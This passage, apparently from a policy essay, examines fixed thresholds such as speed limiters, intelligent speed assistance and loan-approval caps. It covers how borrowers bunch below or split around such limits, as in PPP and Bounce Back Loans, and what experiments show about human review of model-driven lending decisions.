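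Ten years later, two federal agencies proposed speed limiters for vehicles over 26,000 pounds and considered caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph. They estimated that a 65 mph cap would save 63 to 214 lives a year, valued at $716 million to $2.4 billion, and would reduce fuel and emissions costs by another $848 million. Even the low estimate of total benefits, about $1.56 billion, roughly equalled the highest annual cost they gave for any of the three speeds.

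These figures come from the Federal Register notice that withdrew the proposal in July 2025, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025). The withdrawal also ended a second attempt, begun in 2022, which had drawn more than 15,000 comments against and about 300 in support. The counts measure how strongly truckers felt and how well they were organised, but they don't measure whether limiters work.

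The agencies' main reason was that the estimate covered only how severe crashes would be, not how many there would be. A truck that slows from 75 to 65 mph has 25% less energy, so a crash into stationary traffic would almost certainly do less harm. But if slower trucks caused enough extra crashes, total harm could rise. Some commenters cited foreign studies of crash rates after limiters became compulsory. The agencies replied that the limiters might not have caused the changes, and that drivers and trucks differ between countries.

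Individual drivers who opposed the proposal worried most often about speed differences between cars and trucks. Drivers who come up behind a slow truck have to brake or change lanes, and some will take risks to get past. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, replied that cars and trucks already travel at different speeds. The severity of a rear-end crash also depends on the difference in speed. A car at 75 mph approaches a truck at 65 mph with a difference of only 10 mph, but a truck at 75 mph approaches stopped traffic with a difference of 75 mph. The agencies found that research on speed differences and crash rates gave varying results.

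Overtaking is a more predictable problem. Suppose a truck capped at 65 mph has to gain 300 feet to pass one capped at 64. That takes almost three and a half minutes and 3.7 miles, with cars queuing behind both trucks. At 70 mph, it would take 34 seconds. Designers could let a truck exceed the cap briefly to overtake, but drivers could then use the allowance for other purposes. Automated trucks in a fleet with identical caps would at least not need to overtake one another.

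The agencies also argued that automatic emergency braking might prevent many of the same crashes, in which case limiters would save fewer lives. But the two devices also work better together, since a truck at 65 mph needs 25% less braking distance than one at 75. Their concern about costs was stronger. A trucker who drives the legal maximum of 11 hours covers 770 miles at 70 mph and 715 at 65, so the same freight would need about 8% more driving time. The extra trucks on the road could also cause some crashes.

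Finally, all three proposed caps were below the legal speed on many rural highways in more than half of the states. The rule would have prevented truckers from driving at speeds their states consider safe, which the agencies saw as a threat to state authority. New trucks still have the electronics to limit their speed, so companies can set their own caps.

### Intelligent Speed Assistance in Europe

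Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) avoids that conflict because its limit changes with the posted speed limit. The vehicle gets the posted limit from a map, a camera that reads signs, or both. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions, some that only warn the driver and others that restrict acceleration.

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on new car models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024. ISA is a soft limit because the driver can always override it or switch it off, though it comes back on whenever the car restarts. Manufacturers may also choose a warning instead of active speed control.

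The EU-funded project PROSPER predicted that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) would reduce road deaths in six countries by 19% to 28% if it spread through the market, and by 26% to 50% if governments required it. Yahoodik and colleagues also cite estimates of 21% fewer deaths in the Netherlands and a third fewer crashes on British roads with a 70 mph limit. Most of these figures are projections from models, which depend on assumptions about how often drivers will leave the system on. They don't measure the effect of the EU's rule, and they apply poorly to cars that only sound a warning.

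Transport for London has fitted active ISA to nearly 5,000 buses and other vehicles. On one route it studied, the share of time buses spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1%, and on another it fell from 17.8% to 3.3%. But professional drivers on fixed routes, whose employer chose the device, may behave differently from private motorists.

### New York City's trial

New York City fitted active ISA to about 500 of its own vehicles, including saloon cars, dump trucks and school buses. The device stopped drivers from accelerating once they were 11 mph over the posted limit. It didn't operate the brakes, so a vehicle could still exceed that threshold when it rolled downhill or entered a slower zone. Drivers could also press a button to suspend the device for 15 seconds.

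Yahoodik and colleagues compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 similar ones without ISA over the 60 days before activation and the 60 days after. They counted only time when the driver had a realistic chance to speed, defined as driving no slower than 5 mph below the limit. In the ISA vehicles, the share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17% to 1.14%, a drop of 64%. In the vehicles without ISA, it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%.

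The comparison group makes it unlikely that weather or a general change in traffic explains the drop, but the city didn't assign the devices at random, and the groups came from different mixes of agencies. Severe speeding was also rare to begin with. Only about a fifth of recorded driving met the researchers' criteria, so the drop was from about 39 minutes of severe speeding per 100 hours of driving before ISA to 14 minutes after. Speeding by less than 11 mph, which the device allowed, didn't change.

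The effect varied by road type. The last column below compares the energy of a vehicle driving 11 mph over the limit with its energy at the limit.

| Posted limit | Time over the threshold before ISA | Time after ISA | Reduction | Energy at 11 mph over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.70% | 0.35% | 50% | 2.1 times |
| 35 mph | 13.56% | 4.86% | 64% | 1.7 times |
| 50 mph | 5.38% | 0.98% | 82% | 1.5 times |

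The threshold was therefore most generous on the slowest streets, where people walk and cycle. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest a margin of 10% or 20% of the posted limit instead. A 20% margin would allow 30 mph in a 25 mph zone and 60 mph in a 50 mph zone. In both zones, a vehicle at the maximum allowed speed would have 1.44 times the kinetic energy it has at the posted limit.

The city also tried ISA on 130 vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or alerts. Severe speeding fell by 49% in the first 30 days, while milder speeding rose slightly. These results are preliminary and lack a comparison group. In both sets of vehicles, a larger share of the worst speeders improved than of those who sped least. Some of that difference is probably regression to the mean, since drivers who had an unusually bad month tend to have a more ordinary one next.

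None of this measures crashes, and the 2.9 million miles the fleet had driven with ISA by October 2024 are far too few to show an effect on deaths. Cities Today reported that an earlier test on 50 of the vehicles found 36% fewer hard-braking events, which suggests calmer driving but is only an indirect measure of safety. The city was confident enough to announce an expansion to 2,100 vehicles, according to DCAS (2024), the department that runs its fleet.

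### Wrong maps and the override button

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can apply the wrong limit. In New York, fast roads run above or beside slow ones, and the device sometimes chose the limit for the wrong road. A van held to a local street's limit on a highway endangers its occupants and the traffic behind it. Staff corrected the worst locations by hand and allowed higher speeds where traffic moves much faster than the posted limit, such as on the Brooklyn Bridge.

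The researchers later noticed that the device's map and the separate tracking system they used to monitor the fleet were often wrong in the same places. This is close to a common-cause failure, because a manager who checked the tracking data for speeding could be misled where the limiter was wrong. The researchers had to correct the tracking data before they could use it. An automated car that takes speed limits from a map faces the same problem, and may have no driver to notice the error.

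When ISA devices lose the satellite signal, they also need a fallback, which is either no limit or a preset top speed. The preset speed is safer if the signal fails often, because it keeps some cap in place, but it has to be high enough for the fastest road the vehicle might be on.

The override button lets drivers merge quickly when they need to and deal with errors the designers missed. In the 50-vehicle test, drivers used it about 600 times over almost 215,000 kilometres, or roughly once every 360 kilometres. Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) emphasised that drivers had disabled the cap hundreds of times in four months, but at 15 seconds each, 600 uses add up to only two and a half hours. As with nurses and infusion pumps, the number of overrides doesn't show how many were justified.

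### Repeat speeders and personal liberty

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required new cars to warn drivers who exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 mph, but not to slow the car. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that vehicle standards are a federal matter and that NHTSA was already studying the technology.

Laws aimed at dangerous drivers have done better. Washington, D.C., and the states of Virginia and Washington have all passed laws providing for limiters in the cars of people with serious speeding offences. Virginia's took effect in July 2026, and Washington State's is due to follow in 2029. New York's results for habitual speeders are encouraging for these programmes, but they come from employees in city vehicles, whereas a convicted driver could borrow someone else's car.

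Some people who commented on the truck proposal called it government overreach. The objection is strongest against a fixed cap below the legal limit, which prevents driving at some legal speeds. It is weaker against ISA set at or above the posted limit, since nobody has a right to drive at 80 mph in a 65 mph zone and the danger falls partly on others. A driver might have a good reason to speed for a few seconds, which an override would allow, but the car would still continually monitor its location and speed, which raises privacy questions.

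In an IIHS survey of 1,802 U.S. drivers, 64% found a speeding warning acceptable and 52% said the same of a device that prevents speeding. People who often speed were less willing to accept either, so a voluntary scheme would probably miss the drivers whom such a device would restrict most.

A cap on a driverless car raises less of a liberty problem, because there is no driver to restrict. But a cap of 60 km/h rather than 130 would add about 16 minutes to a 30-kilometre motorway trip, and some passengers would drive themselves instead. If they drive less safely than the software, a cap that makes each automated trip safer could still lead to more injuries overall.

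## How people and firms behave around a fixed threshold

A caterer wants $110,000 from a lender whose model immediately approves loans of up to $100,000 and passes anything larger to an officer. If she knows about the limit, she may well ask for $100,000. Even if the lender doesn't publish the limit, a broker can work it out after a few applications. Coinbase's refusal messages even include the amount left under a trading agent's limit.

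Economists call this response bunching, because requests pile up just below the limit. Bunching reduces the lender's exposure, since the caterer borrows less than she wanted. Splitting is more harmful. Someone who wants $300,000 can apply for $100,000 through each of three companies, and if all three loans go bad, the lender loses as much as it would have without the cap. The earlier capped-loss calculation assumed that a cap wouldn't increase the number of errors, but splitting does. An applicant can also inflate the figures behind a request. If the lender limits loans to a quarter of annual turnover, a shop that exaggerates its turnover can get a loan that is under the limit but too large for the shop.

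### Why an honest borrower might ask for less

Let k be what a review costs the caterer in paperwork and delay, and r the value to her of each extra dollar of loan, after interest. She will settle for the cap c instead of the larger amount v if

r(v − c) < k

Suppose requests above $100,000 require human review, a review costs an applicant $1,000, and each extra dollar she receives is worth 5 cents to her. She will reduce her request by up to $20,000 to avoid the review. Requests between $100,000 and $120,000 will therefore tend to drop to $100,000 without anyone cheating. An applicant with forged accounts will accept a larger reduction, because an officer might spot the forgery.

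*Screen Now, Save Later?* (Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, 2023) models two reasons for firms to stay below a threshold. Above it, every firm has to do paperwork, but only fraudulent firms face a higher risk of punishment. More paperwork makes both honest and fraudulent firms bunch more just below the threshold, while a higher risk of punishment affects only the fraudulent ones. Researchers can therefore judge what a threshold does by checking which firms bunch.

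Researchers measure bunching at a threshold by comparing the number of requests of each size with the number they would expect without the threshold. They usually have to estimate the expected number, and the estimate must account for people's preference for round figures, since most thresholds are round figures too. *Incentivezing Banks as Conduits*, a paper on government-backed lending, traces the method to income tax, where some people report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins.

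### The Paycheck Protection Program

Aman-Rana and colleagues had a better comparison, because the US Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) ran first without a paperwork threshold and then with one. In 2020 and 2021, the program lent about $800 billion to small businesses through private lenders, and the government forgave loans that firms spent on wages and other permitted costs. In the first phase, firms submitted the same documents whatever the size of the loan. In January 2021, the Small Business Administration (SBA), which managed the program, changed the rule for second loans. To qualify, a firm's receipts had to have fallen by over 25%, but only firms that wanted more than $150,000 had to send proof. The others just had to keep it.

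In records of nearly 11.5 million loans, Aman-Rana and colleagues found no significant jump in the number of loans at $150,000 in the first phase but a very clear one in the second, with the excess loans falling between $136,000 and $150,000. Among firms with a first loan above $150,000 and no sign of irregularity, about 90% asked for more than $150,000 again. Firms whose first loan had exceeded the legal maximum for their number of employees were 11% less likely than other firms to do so. They cut their loans by about $18,000 more per employee than other large borrowers did, but they didn't leave the program or report fewer employees.

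Aman-Rana and colleagues estimate that the requirement prevented $744 million in overpayments, or about $3,550 for each firm it affected. Even firms that bunched had fewer irregularities in the second phase than in the first.

This looks more like abuse than ordinary adjustment, but some of the evidence is weaker than it seems. According to the study, overpaid firms were about 2.5 times as likely as others to bunch. But it counted a firm as bunching only if its first loan was above $150,000, and it compared these firms with all the rest, including those with small first loans. Overpayments were more common among large loans, so part of the difference comes from how the study defined bunching. Congress had also simplified forgiveness for loans of up to $150,000 in December 2020, which gave honest firms another reason not to borrow more than that. That may be why first-time borrowers, whom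 the document rule didn't cover, appear to have bunched too.

Lenders used very little judgment in Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) decisions, whether or not a computer was involved. They collected borrowers' signed statements, bore no credit risk and faced no penalty if a statement was false. *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2021) describes online lenders that rely on app interfaces and screening algorithms, but Aman-Rana and colleagues don't separate automated approvals from staff approvals.

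The program's better-known threshold was $2 million. On 28 April 2020, 25 days after lending began, the Treasury Secretary announced a "full audit" of every loan above that amount, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Mnuchin* (2020). Firms that had already borrowed could no longer adjust their requests. Lenders had their own reason to prefer loans under $2 million. Their fee fell from 3% to 1% above that amount, so a bank would earn nearly $60,000 on a loan just under the threshold and about $20,000 on one just over it. In the second phase, $2 million was also the most any firm could borrow. A cluster of loans there would be hard to interpret for these reasons, and Aman-Rana and colleagues don't measure one.

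### Bounce Back Loans

Britain's Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which ran from May 2020 to March 2021, let a business borrow up to 25% of its annual turnover, to a maximum of £50,000. Applicants stated their own turnover, lenders didn't have to check whether applicants could afford the loan, and the government guaranteed the full amount. Most borrowers were supposed to receive the money within 24 to 48 hours. According to the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021), nearly 35% of the 1.5 million loans were for exactly £50,000, and these loans made up 58% of the money lent.

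The spike is enormous, but it is weak evidence of abuse. Any business with a turnover of at least £200,000 that wanted £50,000 or more would have legitimately borrowed exactly £50,000, and the first year was interest-free. Many borrowers also took less than they could have, since 45% later qualified to increase their loans. But smaller businesses were not entitled to the maximum. The Bank of England's *What types of businesses have used government guaranteed loan schemes* found that around 40% of borrowers had a turnover below £100,000, which entitled them to less than £25,000.

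A small business could still get £50,000 by claiming a turnover of £200,000.

| True turnover | Proper maximum loan | Overstatement needed to get £50,000 | Extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| £180,000 | £45,000 | 11% | £5,000 |
| £160,000 | £40,000 | 25% | £10,000 |
| £100,000 | £25,000 | 100% | £25,000 |
| £40,000 | £10,000 | 400% | £40,000 |

The government decided not to focus investigations on businesses that had overstated their turnover by less than 25%, unless there were other signs of fraud. The Treasury argued that a small overstatement could be an honest mistake and that the borrower might still repay. That argument is reasonable, but the policy creates a second threshold. A shop with a turnover of £161,000 could claim a turnover of £200,000 with little risk of an investigation. The National Audit Office described the policy only after the scheme had closed, so few borrowers could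 have planned around it, but applicants to a similar scheme could.

Nobody knows how much borrowers overstated their turnover. The state-owned British Business Bank ranked false turnover as the scheme's top fraud risk. Yet the official fraud estimate, which started at 11% of loans and later fell to 7.5%, left out borrowers who got a larger loan by overstating turnover.

*Default, Fraud, and Fraud Classification in UK COVID-19 Loan Schemes* (Wilson and Kacer, 2026) offers indirect evidence from about a million Covid loans to limited companies, mostly Bounce Back Loans. With other measured characteristics held equal, a loan twice the size had about 2.5 times the odds of a default that the lender labelled as fraud, and about 1.2 times the odds of a default of any kind. Fraudsters thus seem to have sought larger loans. But the largest banks used the fraud label far more readily than newer competitors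 did. The study is also a preprint and doesn't measure bunching.

Splitting seems to have been rarer. The scheme allowed one loan per business or group, but lenders had no easy way to spot duplicates until June 2020, when 61% of the money had gone out (two-thirds, according to the UK's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner). The accountants Oliver Elliot cite a British Business Bank letter saying that 13,000 businesses may have had more than one loan. That would be less than 1% of borrowers, though the count might miss people who applied through companies with no obvious connection.

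Wilson and Kacer describe online lenders such as Funding Circle as largely automated, but the main banks handled most of these applications. With so few checks to make, a bank employee would have had little more chance than a program to notice a false turnover figure.

### Mortgages and cash deposits

American mortgages bunch at the conforming loan limit mostly because borrowers make ordinary adjustments. The limit is the largest home loan that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy from lenders, and borrowers pay a higher interest rate above it. DeFusco and Paciorek (2017), in *The Interest Rate Elasticity of Mortgage Demand*, used this bunching to estimate how borrowers respond to interest rates. Their working paper (2014) drew on more than 2.7 million mortgages. They found that a rate one percentage point higher reduces demand for first mortgages by 2% to 3%.

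About a third of that reduction came from borrowers who took out a second mortgage, so total mortgage debt fell by only 1.5% to 2%. If the limit were $500,000, for example, a buyer who needed $540,000 might lawfully split the loan, borrowing $500,000 on one mortgage and $40,000 on another. The limit determines who may buy the mortgage afterwards, so it applies whether a person or a program approved the loan. When a lender sets its own cap, a fall in large requests can likewise overstate the fall in what customers owe.

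Cash deposits just under a reporting threshold are closer to deliberate evasion. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 to the government. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, guidance from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several days. The bank doesn't have to add these deposits together for the $10,000 report, but it should report them as suspicious if the customer meant to avoid that report. The FFIEC, the council of US bank supervisors, defines this practice, called structuring, to include deposits spread across several banks. The pattern alone doesn't prove an offence, because a restaurant might take in $9,000 a day. The bank accepts cash above or below the threshold, so the threshold triggers a report and doesn't limit automated approvals.

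*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) examines ten years of banks' suspicious-activity reports and finds a statistically significant rise in this kind of splitting after many cash businesses closed in spring 2020. It suggests that criminals had previously mixed illegal cash with those businesses' takings. That is plausible, but the reports count only what banks noticed, and banks may have become more alert. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, avoids that problem by studying cryptocurrency transactions directly, and finds that customers adjusted the size of their transactions to avoid screening above a threshold.

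### What the threshold costs honest applicants

A British business that needed £60,000 instead of £50,000 had to use a different Covid loan scheme, in which lenders assessed whether the business was viable. Wilson and Kacer report that approval took several weeks on average and that lenders often refused. An owner who asked for only £50,000 could have the money in two days.

Large but sound applicants may also give up. Among large PPP borrowers with clean records that borrowed again, about a tenth dropped to $150,000 or less for their second loan. Some of them probably needed less money, so the paperwork pushed down at most that tenth. But any firm that paid taxes already had the documents, and a loan officer reviewing the application would usually ask for more. Aman-Rana and colleagues also cite studies in which application and reporting requirements kept poor American households from getting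 benefits they were entitled to.

A single national threshold is stricter where prices or wages are high. The PPP generally lent two and a half months' pay, so a firm reached $150,000 with 12 employees if its average salary was $60,000, and with 24 if it was $30,000. The higher-paying firm had to send documents although it was half the size and no more likely to be lying. A cap on automatic mortgage approvals would likewise send loans for ordinary flats in San Francisco to an officer and let through loans for large houses in Ohio.

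Inflation has made the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold stricter. The threshold dates from the early 1970s and had not changed by 2024, although consumer prices had risen more than sevenfold. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted roughly 167 million reports in ten years, or about 46,000 a day. If the threshold had kept up with prices, banks would report only deposits above about $70,000.

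### Aggregate limits and random checks

The obvious way to counter splitting is to add up an applicant's loans. The US Treasury presumed that PPP borrowers with loans under $2 million had applied in good faith, but it counted loans to affiliated companies together, as Fisher Phillips' *Businesses That Obtained PPP Loans Under $2M Will Not Be Audited* explains. Three affiliated companies with loans of $900,000 each would therefore have exceeded the threshold.

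It is hard to know which applicants are related. The public PPP data had no unique number for each firm, so Aman-Rana and colleagues matched names and addresses, and could link only 72% of second loans to a first. Looser matching would link more of them but would also combine unrelated firms. The study of online PPP lenders used several loans to businesses at the same home address as one sign of fraud. ECONorthwest's *Comment on UT Study* questions how useful such signs are for identifying fraud, and a married couple may well run two genuine businesses from one house.

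Random checks below the threshold remove the safe zone, because no amount guarantees an escape from review. They are a weak deterrent unless they are frequent or the penalty is severe. If an applicant gains G by cheating, has a chance a of being caught, and must then return the money and pay a penalty F, cheating pays on average when

a < G/(G + F)

Aman-Rana and colleagues note that the US tax authority audited 0.6% of individual returns between 2015 and 2019. At that rate, a penalty would have to be about 166 times the gain to outweigh it, or almost £1.7 million for a gain of £10,000. People don't always calculate like this, and the PPP firms that trimmed their requests reacted strongly to a mere demand for documents.

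Random checks are more useful for measurement. The British government based its fraud estimate on a sample of 1,067 loans, enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. The work cost £1 million, or about £940 a loan, for a scheme that lent £47 billion. A lender that checked 1% of the applications below its cap would learn how often its model is wrong there, but it would also raise its officers' workload from 40 files a day to about 80 and delay some small loans at random.

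Checking after payment avoids the delay. Morse's *Emergency Money* presents this as a tool for emergencies, in which the payer decides later whether recipients may keep the money. It works only if someone has time to check and the money can still be recovered. In Britain, one investigation service had received more than 2,100 reports about Covid loans by October 2021 but could pursue at most 50 cases a year.

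Some checks are simple enough to run on every application, whatever the amount. Wilson and Kacer found 1,904 loans, worth £76 million, to companies that had either dissolved before the pandemic or registered after the government announced the loan scheme. An automatic search of the company register would have caught all of them.

### Limits that move

An indexed limit rises with prices. For example, a federal agency adjusts the conforming loan limit each year as house prices change, and allows higher limits in expensive counties. A lender that indexes its cap doesn't have to argue over each increase. However, a house price index raises the cap fastest in a boom, when a model trained on rising prices is most likely to be too optimistic, as Zillow's was. A general price index is steadier but doesn't account for higher prices in expensive regions.

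Limits can also vary with risk. American banks may exempt certain customers from the reports required for cash transactions over $10,000, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) concluded that banks could use these exemptions more without making the reports less useful to the police. Exemptions work when the bank knows the customer well. Varying limits is harder for a lender that sets them from a risk score, because an applicant who inflates her turnover improves her score and raises her limit.

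Risk-based rules can also select far too many cases. *The Great Pandemic Swindle*, by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that the Small Business Administration flagged nearly 2.3 million Paycheck Protection Program loans for further review, covering about a quarter of the program's money. The government later forgave 95% of all the dollars lent. Many flags may have been false alarms, but an agency with that many files would struggle to determine which ones.

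A lender could instead make the chance of review rise gradually, from zero at $60,000 to 100% at $140,000. The caterer who trims her request from $110,000 to $100,000 would reduce her chance of review only from 63% to 50%, so she has less reason to trim it. But one of two identical bakeries could be reviewed and the other not, and a fraudster could still avoid review by submitting several applications for $60,000 each.

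### The case for one fixed number

An auditor can test a fixed cap of $100,000 with a single search for automatic approvals above that amount. To test a limit that varies with risk, she has to reconstruct each applicant's limit at the time of the decision, from data that may have changed since. A manager who wants more business has to raise a fixed cap openly, but he can loosen a risk-based limit by changing a weight in a formula that few people read.

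The Bounce Back scheme had both a proportional limit, 25% of turnover, and a fixed limit of £50,000. The proportional limit adjusted to the size of the business, which was fairer in principle, but it failed whenever the borrower lied about turnover. The fixed limit didn't depend on information from the borrower, so a shop that claimed a turnover of £4 million still got no more than £50,000.

That is a strong argument for using a fixed number to cap the loss on each automatic loan, but a weaker one for using the same number to decide which applications a person reads. Loan size is a crude guide to which applicants are lying, and liars can easily stay under a known limit. A lender could keep $100,000 as a hard limit on automatic approvals, reconsider it on a fixed date each year, and choose some smaller loans for review by risk and others at random. It would then need more officers, who would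 be worth their salaries only if they recognised enough bad loans.

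## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

A loan officer who reviews a model's recommendations can correct errors, but she can also reverse recommendations that were right. Most experiments measure the net effect by comparing the decisions of people who see a model's answers with the model's answers alone. If the model does better alone, the people are introducing more errors than they correct.

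### Controlled experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. People with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions.

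The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study that used the same screen layout and AI accuracy for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People who saw the AI's answer |
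|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Out of 100 bird photographs, the AI got 27 wrong and the people who saw its answers got 10 wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its errors, or 63%. On hotel reviews, people made four more errors per 100 than the AI because they overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are less accurate than the AI are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

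Approving a large loan probably resembles the hotel reviews more than the birds, because nothing in a loan file shows directly whether the borrower will repay, whereas a bird's markings are visible in the photograph. The officer also chooses between fixed options, such as approving and refusing. For tasks of that kind, the average loss from combining people and AI was 0.27.

In a 2019 experiment closer to lending, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether loan applicants would default and, in a second version, how defendants would behave if a court released them before trial. Seeing a model's risk score sometimes improved the predictions. But participants couldn't tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they didn't adjust their reliance on the score to its accuracy. They weren't loan officers, though, and couldn't phone the applicant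 or ask for another document.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The estimated shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the true shortfall may not have grown. The new estimate uses only 171 of the results because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some mistakes probably remain.

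The newer review links better results to giving the person and the AI different parts of a task. A review threshold divides the loans between the model and the officers, but above the threshold an officer typically repeats the model's whole decision. A lender could instead have the officer concentrate on what the model can't do, such as finding out whether the accounts are genuine.

### When errors are rare

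The AI in the hotel and bird tasks was wrong 27% of the time. The loan model in the earlier examples is wrong on 0.5% of applications, so an officer would read about 200 files for each error, which makes it hard to stay vigilant. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that automation bias affected experts as well as novices and persisted despite training and instruction. People checked less when the machine was reliably right and more carefully when its reliability varied. The paper also cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

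However, when errors are rare, a review can lower accuracy and still save money. Take 1,000 loans of $200,000, and assume as before that the officer catches half of the five errors and wrongly refuses 1% of the sound loans. She corrects two or three decisions and spoils about ten, so accuracy falls. But an error costs 60% of the loan, while a wrongful refusal costs only the 3% profit. Her corrections save about $300,000 and her mistakes cost about $60,000. At $200 a file, her time costs $200,000, which leaves the lender about $40,000 better off. Many of the pooled experiments measured accuracy or error, so a worse result in them doesn't always mean that a lender would lose money.

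### Suppliers who could adjust a model's credit limits

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used a model from the firm Credit2B that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. In November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the companies a slider that raised or lowered the recommended limit, and told them to use it when they had private information about a customer.

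Over the next two months, the lenders with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the others. The debts owed to them also became less likely to go to a collection agency. The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts. The model presumably had little information about these firms. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts.

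This is fairly good evidence that people help when they know something the model doesn't, but it has limits. The lenders without the slider could also depart somewhat from the model, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than with the model alone. Two months is a short period, and the main measure counted payments up to 30 days late, most of which may have arrived eventually. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

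Costello and colleagues think the lenders departed from the model not only because they had private information, but also because they accepted more risk in exchange for sales. In the working paper, the slider led to more late payments among customers who bought from many competing suppliers, while the lenders' total orders grew much faster. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports only that the effects were more pronounced in competitive markets, so this part of the result is harder to interpret.

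### Car loans decided by people or by a program

Human judgement fared less well in car lending. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a large American car lender that launched a program in 2013 to do the work of its underwriters, the employees who approve loans and set their terms. For a time, the lender randomly assigned each application to either the program or an underwriter. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans. The program's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a reduction of 6.8%. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher.

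The program's advantage was greatest on difficult loans. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, the underwriters' results got much worse while the program's stayed fairly stable. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by how far off a prediction of default was likely to be.

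Part of the difference came from incentives. The underwriters were bidding against other lenders, and their employer required special approval and a higher rate when a risky borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, the underwriters took on riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the default rate on loans in that range was 8 percentage points lower for the program than for the underwriters. A threshold can therefore distort reviewers' decisions as well as applicants' requests.

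### Complex loans and large ones

Costello and colleagues' experiment let people adjust a model's answer, while Jansen and colleagues' compared people with a program that replaced them. The suppliers in the first also dealt with their customers regularly and bore the loss if one didn't pay. The car underwriters in the second worked from applications that dealers sent in, and they wanted to win the loan.

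A loan can be hard to judge because information is missing, or because there is a lot of information to combine. A loan officer can help find missing information, for example by phoning a bakery that has applied and learning that it has just signed a contract with a supermarket. She is likely to do worse than a model at combining a lot of information.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found signs that human review both helped and hurt at a Chinese lender to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms, and an officer then meets the applicant online and decides. The paper compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. The officers did slightly better than the model on 52% of the loans, but their worst decisions were so costly that they did worse on average,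 by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

Officers added more value when their notes included information that the model lacked, such as a son's promise to help with repayments. They added less when the borrower had loans elsewhere, when they had little experience of the borrower's industry, or when they had a personal connection with the borrower. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation in officers' results than the extra information did. Chen and colleagues also describe Liu's study of another Chinese lender, where officers used fewer facts than a machine-learning model and put more weight on striking ones.

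Chen's results are little help in estimating catch rates, because the sample includes only loans that the officers approved. It omits any bad loan that the model recommended and an officer refused. The lender had also brought officers back because its model was refusing too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates. The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample, so the officers were mostly overturning its refusals.

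Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with the researcher Tian Lu, describes a field experiment with a similar result. Loan officers improved on an already highly accurate algorithm by making a small number of corrections. Officers who could see the factors behind each recommendation didn't disagree much more often than the others, but their overrides were more selective and effective because they could notice when the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The officers mainly corrected refusals of good applicants, without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu doesn't say how large the improvement was.

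The lenders in Costello's study made many small cuts to credit limits and a few large increases, so their biggest changes also favoured customers they thought the model had underrated. The lending research therefore provides better evidence on whether people can find good borrowers than on whether they can stop bad loans, which is the purpose of a review threshold.

It also mostly concerns complexity and private information rather than loan size. A larger loan can pay for more of the officer's time, and perhaps for a visit to the bakery, which would help with missing information. But larger businesses usually have more complicated accounts, and an officer who earns a bonus on volume has more reason to approve a large loan than a small one. Human judgement could help more or less as loans grow, depending on which effects are stronger.

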